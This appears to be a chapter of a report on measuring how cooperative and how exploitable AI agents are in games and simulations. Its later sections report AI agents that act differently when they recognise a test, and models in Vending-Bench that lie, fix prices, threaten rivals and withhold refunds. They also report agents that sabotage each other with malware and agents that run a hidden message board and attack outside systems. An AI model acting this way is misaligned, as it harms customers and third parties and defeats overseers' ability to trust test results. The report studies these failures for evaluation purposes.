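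For these intermediate opponents, the researchers used UCT, an algorithm that learns from sample games against the agent. UCT plays at random with no samples and converges to a best response as the number of samples grows without limit. The researchers built strategies to do well against UCT opponents with a given number of samples, from 1,000 upwards, and compared them with a strategy very close to equilibrium. Each specialised strategy earned more than the near-equilibrium one against UCT opponents with the number of samples it was built for, or fewer. Opponents with far more samples could exploit the specialised strategies, so a worst-case score would have ranked them well below the near-equilibrium strategy, even though weaker exploiters could not beat them.

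The budget curve for a trained exploiter shows the same thing for other agents. A tester can summarise the curve by reporting the exploiter's gain at a few fixed budgets.

An exploiter panel is a response function if the opponent always picks the member that earns the opponent the most. Davis and colleagues call this a "pretty-good response", because it is the best reply within a limited set. In a zero-sum game, the agent's score is then the least it will earn against any opponent limited to that set, even one that misjudges the agent and picks the wrong reply. This guarantee does not hold in the prisoner's dilemma. The most profitable exploiter leaves tit-for-tat with 27 points over ten rounds, but an opponent that mistakes it for an unconditional cooperator and always defects leaves it with 9.

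### Scores relative to a population

Performance in games that are not zero-sum depends on the population of players, so Tewolde and colleagues score each language model in three ways. As described earlier, the mean averages equally over all pairings, and the fitness averages against the mix of models that remains after 1,000 steps of simulated selection. The third score, the deviation rating, is a rank. It is based on a scenario in which each user follows a recommendation about which model to use, and the recommendations are chosen to make switching to any fixed model as unattractive as possible. A model ranks higher the less a user would lose by switching to it.

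Adding copies of a model to the set does not change the deviation ratings, whereas it can change an average considerably. The three scores disagree most clearly in the games with contracts, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates:

| Model | Mean | Fitness | Deviation rating (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | 1.14 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
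| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 1.06 | 0.98 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.78 | 0.71 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.37 | 4.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes fifth by mean and fourth by fitness. Its score rises after selection because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which occasionally defected, become rarer. Claude itself has not changed, so its fitness mostly reflects how well it scores once the agents that exploited it have gone. In one of these games, Qwen3-30B fell from second-best in the original population to second-worst after selection.

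The main purpose of the benchmark was to compare ways of making cooperation worthwhile. In the reputation games, players change partners every round and can see each partner's past moves. In the mediation games, a player can let a third party choose its move, and the third party takes into account who else has done so. The average payoffs over all the models were:

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
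|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection made cooperation nearly universal wherever players could repeat the game, use a mediator or sign contracts. These arrangements therefore look effective, but the result gives little evidence of how exploitable each model is, because few defectors remain. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, lists exploitation of weaker agents as ongoing work and adds that the ranking applies to these particular versions of each arrangement. Each combination of models ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing.

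A two-part report therefore needs to list the other agents beside any payoff from cross-play. A fixed panel makes the population explicit, and results from different studies are comparable if they use the same panel.

### Statistical error

The cooperative result is an average, so chance is as likely to raise it as to lower it, and more matches make it more precise. The exploitation result is often the largest of several noisy estimates, so luck tends to raise it, as in Welfare Diplomacy. van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the largest estimate is too high on average unless the best option is certain to come out on top. The average excess for M exploiters is at most:

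√[(M − 1)/M × the sum of the estimates' variances]

With ten exploiters, each with a standard error of 2 points, the limit is 6 points. If all ten are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, the excess averages about 3.1 points.

In the rock-paper-scissors benchmark, nobody can exploit a player that chooses at random, so its exploitability should be 0. Lanctot and colleagues measured 9.31 when they averaged over the 50 latest evaluations and 1.20 when they averaged over 1,000 matches. If each evaluation was a single match against every bot, luck alone would produce about 8 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. An agent with a measured exploitability of 9 could therefore be impossible to exploit if the score came from the first procedure, but not if it came from the second.

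Scoring the chosen exploiter in fresh matches removes this excess, but the tester may have chosen the wrong exploiter. Suppose two exploiters really gain 10 and 8 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 2. The tester will pick the weaker one about 24% of the time. The true maximum is 10, but on average reusing the first measurements gives 10.4 and fresh matches give 9.5. Van Hasselt shows that the underestimate from fresh matches can be larger than the overestimate from reuse, as it is here, and that for most kinds of data no method avoids both errors.

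Fresh matches are still the better choice, because an incomplete search also makes the result too low. If the tester reuses scores, luck raises the estimate and the incomplete search lowers it, so the tester can't tell whether the result is too high or too low. With fresh scores, both errors tend to make the agent look safer than it is, so the tester can report a lower bound on exploitability, with a confidence interval for the exploiter they found.

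Small errors can also greatly change a comparison. In the break-even example, suspicious tit-for-tat saves 1 point against a defector. If this figure came from an experiment with a standard error of 0.5, its 95% interval would run from about 0 to 2, and the break-even share could be anywhere from 72% to nearly 100%. One agent can also appear to dominate another by luck. To check for this, the tester can resample the recorded matches many times and count how often the dominance remains. If two agents faced the same partners under the same conditions, the tester should calculate the error of the difference between them, which is often smaller than their separate errors suggest.

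### A sample report

Tewolde proposes "mechanism cards" for arrangements such as contracts, which would state what was tested, how it performed and which failures occurred. A similar card would suit a target agent. The supplier results in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* supply most of what it needs. First come the conditions:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Game | A catering contract over 11 weeks, with payment and production in alternate weeks |
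| Instruction to the agent | Maximise its own payoff |
| Cooperative partner | A scripted customer that pays as agreed until it sees the supplier break the contract |
| Exploiter | A scripted customer that never pays |
| Reference payoff | 0, which a supplier can guarantee itself by buying no ingredients |
| Sample | The same 180 contracts for every supplier and customer |
| Search for stronger exploiters | None |

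The table below gives average results with standard errors. The last column is for a scripted supplier that keeps to the contract until the customer breaks it.

| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Scripted supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff with the cooperative customer | 53.9 ± 3.2 | 40.7 ± 3.2 | 54.7 ± 3.0 | 49.0 ± 2.7 |
| The same, without profits from periods of breach | 41.1 ± 2.9 | 39.5 ± 3.2 | 44.9 ± 2.6 | 49.0 ± 2.7 |
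| Contracts that the supplier broke first | 41.7% ± 3.7 | 16.1% ± 2.7 | 28.9% ± 3.4 | 2.8% ± 1.2 |
| Cooperative customer's payoff | to add | to add | to add | to add |
| Exploitation loss | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 11.4 ± 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Exploiter's gain | to add | to add | to add | to add |

The study's main tables list only the supplier's payoff. Adding a row for the customer's payoff would show how much harm the broken contracts did, and a row for the exploiter's gain would show whether refusing to pay was profitable.

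GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Claude Opus 5 on every measure in the table, although the gap in raw payoff is well within the margin of error. Claude lost 19.6 points because it was slow to stop working for a customer that never paid.

Whether GPT-5.6 Sol dominates Gemini 3.6 Flash depends on the measure of cooperation. It does if the measure is payoff without profits from breaches, but its 5.4-point lead on that measure is only about 1.3 standard errors if the two results are independent. If the measure is how often the supplier broke the contract first, neither dominates, because Gemini is clearly more cooperative and GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly harder to exploit. The scripted supplier matches or beats all three models on both cooperation measures and on exploitation loss, but would rank third by raw payoff.

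GPT-5.6 Sol's loss of 0 was measured against only one, very obvious exploiter. A customer that pays for the first few weeks and then stops would be a harder test, and the next version of the report could include it as another row.

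## Whether test results carry over to deployed agents

The catering results come from scripted customers in a simulated contract. A company that deploys one of those models needs to know how it will treat real customers. Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that simulated dilemmas can show this. She explains why in a November 2025 essay and a 2026 workshop paper, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*.

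### Tilli's case against simulated dilemmas

Tilli argues that the games are much simpler than real work. But in more realistic games, poor reasoning can cause a bad result even when the agent is cooperative. Wording that has nothing to do with the payoffs also affects what language models do. Their training data probably includes descriptions of the classic games, so their play may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

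A model that is too incompetent to pursue goals consistently may also cooperate without any strategic reason, and people could wrongly take this as evidence of safety. Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test. Tilli cites recent studies in which models behaved differently when they recognised a test, and she expects this to happen most in simulations that don't resemble the work models currently do.

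Tilli proposes instead measuring separate properties, such as trustworthiness, impartiality and exploitability. Researchers would study how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and how strongly a given agent has it. Testing each property with many different tasks would keep a single game or wording from deciding the result, and agents may find it harder to recognise narrow tasks as tests. Researchers could still use simulations to check their predictions, for example by putting together agents they expect to cooperate and seeing whether they do. Tilli acknowledges that leaving out or misdefining an important property could undermine the analysis.

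### What a two-part report can answer

Exploitability is one of the properties Tilli wants measured, and a tester cannot observe it without an exploiter. She accepts in her workshop paper that some properties appear only in relation to other agents. Matches against exploiters are therefore one way to measure exploitability, as long as the tester uses several games and does not treat the result of one game as a forecast.

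Reporting both measures also makes incompetence easier to detect than a cooperation score alone does. An agent that cooperates because it fails to notice betrayal will lose heavily to a constant defector. But good scores on both measures don't prove strategic understanding, since even a rule as simple as tit-for-tat gets them.

Running the panel with several versions of the prompt partly answers the objection about wording. Suppose an agent loses 1 point to a constant defector when the prompt names the prisoner's dilemma, but 8 points when the prompt describes a delivery contract with the same payoffs. The report should give both figures, because their average would describe neither situation.

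Adding exploiters to a test does not answer the objections about simplicity and test recognition. A ten-round game is still much simpler than a year of purchasing, and an agent that recognises the test can still behave differently than it would in deployment, whichever partner it faces.

### The Concordia contest

A contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, tested how well language-model agents cooperate in new situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which agents write what they want to do and a game master decides what happens. All 25 teams used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the code around it, such as code for memory and planning.

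The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played social dilemmas on a reality show. Teams had two months to develop their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 new scenarios with different settings and partners. As in Melting Pot, copies of an agent made up the majority in some scenarios, and a single copy joined unfamiliar agents in others. Most partners were open to cooperation, but some scenarios included partners who were not.

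On a scale from the lowest possible score (0) to the highest (1), the agents averaged 0.426. Only five did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled the skills that each scenario seemed to need. Expected scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for any of these:

- persuasion
- negotiation
- coordination
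- following conventions
- discouraging antisocial behaviour

The lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which is the skill on the list closest to resisting exploitation.

The ranking changed when the best agents met one another. MegaMind, an entry that chose among several personalities to counter its opponents, came first in the main evaluation. In a final between the top five entries and the baseline, it came last by Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses. Three voting-based methods placed it fourth out of six, so how far it fell is uncertain. An agent that had been fourth by Elo in the main evaluation came first in the final by every method. Its developer had designed it to look for common ground without neglecting its own profit.

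Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios, which Smith and colleagues consider a possible sign of overfitting. Gemma 2 sometimes produced irrelevant text and is far weaker than current models, so the average of 0.426 is poor evidence about today's agents. The change in ranking is more informative, because the finalists had new partners but used the same model. Because the contest's single ranking covers both cooperative and uncooperative partners, it doesn't show which agents lost points to exploitation.

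### What high scores meant in the Melting Pot contest

An earlier contest used Melting Pot itself. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which covered 51 held-out scenarios in four game worlds, and that eight teams beat the best baseline.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, examined whether the high scorers had the abilities that the contest was supposed to measure. The organisers had recorded which of 16 cooperative demands each scenario made. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only demands that went with lower scores, which left seven, including reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions. For each entry, they estimated an ability for each demand and a "base chance", which reflects how well the entry does when a demand is absent. Their model is:

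expected score = the product of seven numbers, one for each demand

Each number is the entry's ability if the scenario makes that demand, and its base chance if it does not. Suppose entry A has a base chance of 0.95 and an ability of 0.6 for every demand, while entry B has a base chance of 0.85 and abilities of 0.9. Their expected scores are:

| Demands in the scenario | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
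| None | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| One | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Two | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Entry B has the stronger cooperative abilities, but entry A would win a contest in which most scenarios made one demand or none.

The real results partly followed this pattern. Higher-scoring entries had significantly higher base chances and were also stronger in some cooperative abilities, but several lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Entries did not differ significantly in forgiveness or teaching. Tešić and colleagues suggest that some leading teams may have specialised in scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage, though they also mention general competence as an explanation.

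The estimates are rough. Some demands appeared in only a few scenarios, and three of them (time pressure, partner choice and ostracism) always appeared together, so the measured ability to handle time pressure could just as well be an ability to choose partners. The model also predicted some entries' scores poorly, and the researchers left those entries out of the ability profiles.

The other players' payoffs support the same conclusion, however. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background players, their unfamiliar partners, with low scores. In one match, two copies of a submitted agent killed the only background player and then shared the territory. This did not count against them because the contest used Melting Pot's main score, which leaves out the background players' payoff.

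### Tuning to a known panel

The winning entry in the Melting Pot contest consisted of hand-written rules for each of the four worlds. Its developers watched where it lost points, adjusted the rules, and gave it a way to distinguish its own copies from background players. The organisers had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit this difference, and had not considered hand-written agents.

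Held-out scenarios were supposed to prevent such tuning, but the organisers suspect that theirs were too similar to the public ones. The same could happen with held-out exploiters. If the hidden part of a panel contains only turncoats that switch in a different round from the public ones, an agent tuned against turncoats will still do well. The tester should therefore hold back at least one whole type of exploiter and report the public and hidden results separately, because a large gap between them would suggest tuning.

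Self-play results can also be misleading when agents recognise their own copies. An agent that cooperated with every copy and defected against everyone else would get a perfect self-play score. Two Concordia entries tried something similar. One tried to detect clones so that identical agents would cooperate, and the other looked for potential colluders and changed its strategy when it found them. They ranked only 20th and 23rd out of 26 by Elo rating.

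### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that behaves well only in tests is harder to detect, because new exploiters do not help if the agent recognises the test from something else. Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat when it thinks it is being tested and otherwise always defects. If it recognises 90% of tests and never mistakes real work for one, its average points over ten rounds are:

| Partner | In tests | In deployment |
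|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 28.4 | 14 |
| Constant defector | 9.1 | 10 |

The test results are close to the 30 and 9 that an agent gets by always playing tit-for-tat. Running more matches would only make the 28.4 more precise.

A tester can vary how much the match looks like a test. The most obvious version would name the game and list the payoffs, while the least obvious would place the same choice inside a long purchasing task. If the results differ, the agent may have recognised the test or may be sensitive to wording. The tester can't tell which from the comparison, but either way the profile from the obvious version is a poor guide to how the agent will behave in deployment. If the results agree, the agent may have recognised every version, so agreement doesn't establish that the results carry over.

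An agent can also recognize a test from the exploiter's behavior. Few real suppliers break every promise from the first day, so a constant defector probably looks more artificial than one that trades honestly for a while before defecting. Records from real work would be better evidence than any disguised test, because a tester can look for cases where a partner broke an agreement and check what the agent did next. However, these cases are not controlled experiments, and competing agents will have dealt with different partners.

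### Harm to third parties

Both results in a profile concern the agent and its partner, but an agent may protect itself in ways that harm others. In Vending-Bench, a simulation from Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business and tries to earn as much money as it can. Several models compete in a version called Vending-Bench Arena. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, Claude lied in the Arena, formed price cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay customers' refunds.

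Anthropic blamed the behaviour on that training combined with training in business skills, and removed both for Claude Opus 4.8. Anderson writes that the behaviour then disappeared. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) no longer found deception or power-seeking of the earlier kind. However, the model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and did much worse financially than earlier Opus and Sonnet models.

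Later models behaved worse again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 set a record on the benchmark while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

Because Anthropic removed both kinds of training at once, the comparison does not show whether resistance to exploitation caused the misconduct. Vending-Bench is also a simulation, with the limits that Tilli describes. But it shows a gap in reports that cover only cooperativeness and exploitability, since a model that ignores refunds could still treat its trading partners well and resist exploiters. Adding the customers' payoff to the report would reveal the harm to them.

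Self-protection can also turn into conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that punitiveness (the tendency to punish others) can support cooperation in one setting and contribute to conflict in another. Anderson describes an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) in which agents sharing a codebase had instructions to convert it to different programming languages. The agents often escalated to extreme measures, including sabotaging one another with malware. A tester should therefore record how an agent defended itself as well as how many points it saved.

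### Collusion and group behaviour

Agents that cooperate well with each other can harm third parties. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) lists collusion as a separate kind of failure from conflict and miscoordination. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma are sellers, and cooperating means keeping prices high. Two tit-for-tat sellers earn 30 points each over ten rounds, 20 more than if they had competed. If customers lose 6 points in each round of high prices, both sellers would still have good profiles, even though customers lose 60 points in total and the sellers gain only 40 between them.

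Anderson describes a similar case outside games, in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently set up a hidden message board, shared exploits on it and attacked another company's systems. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to other agents. Such deference makes an agent a good teammate but also easy to exploit. A panel could test for it with a friendly partner that asks the agent to join in something its user has not authorised. Refusing should count in the agent's favour, even though it would lower the agent's cooperation rate.

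Testing agents one at a time can also miss dangers that arise only in a group. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still be unsafe together. A hacking group exploited a related weakness in 2025 by splitting a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate copies of Claude. Anderson found almost no multi-agent tests in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. The exceptions were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

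An exploiter panel also cannot measure miscoordination, where agents want compatible outcomes but fail to coordinate. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks neglect these situations and concentrate on conflict. For example, two delivery agents that meet in a narrow corridor may both step to the same side and block each other, even though neither gains from it. To measure this risk, the tester would have to run the agent with the other agents it will work with.
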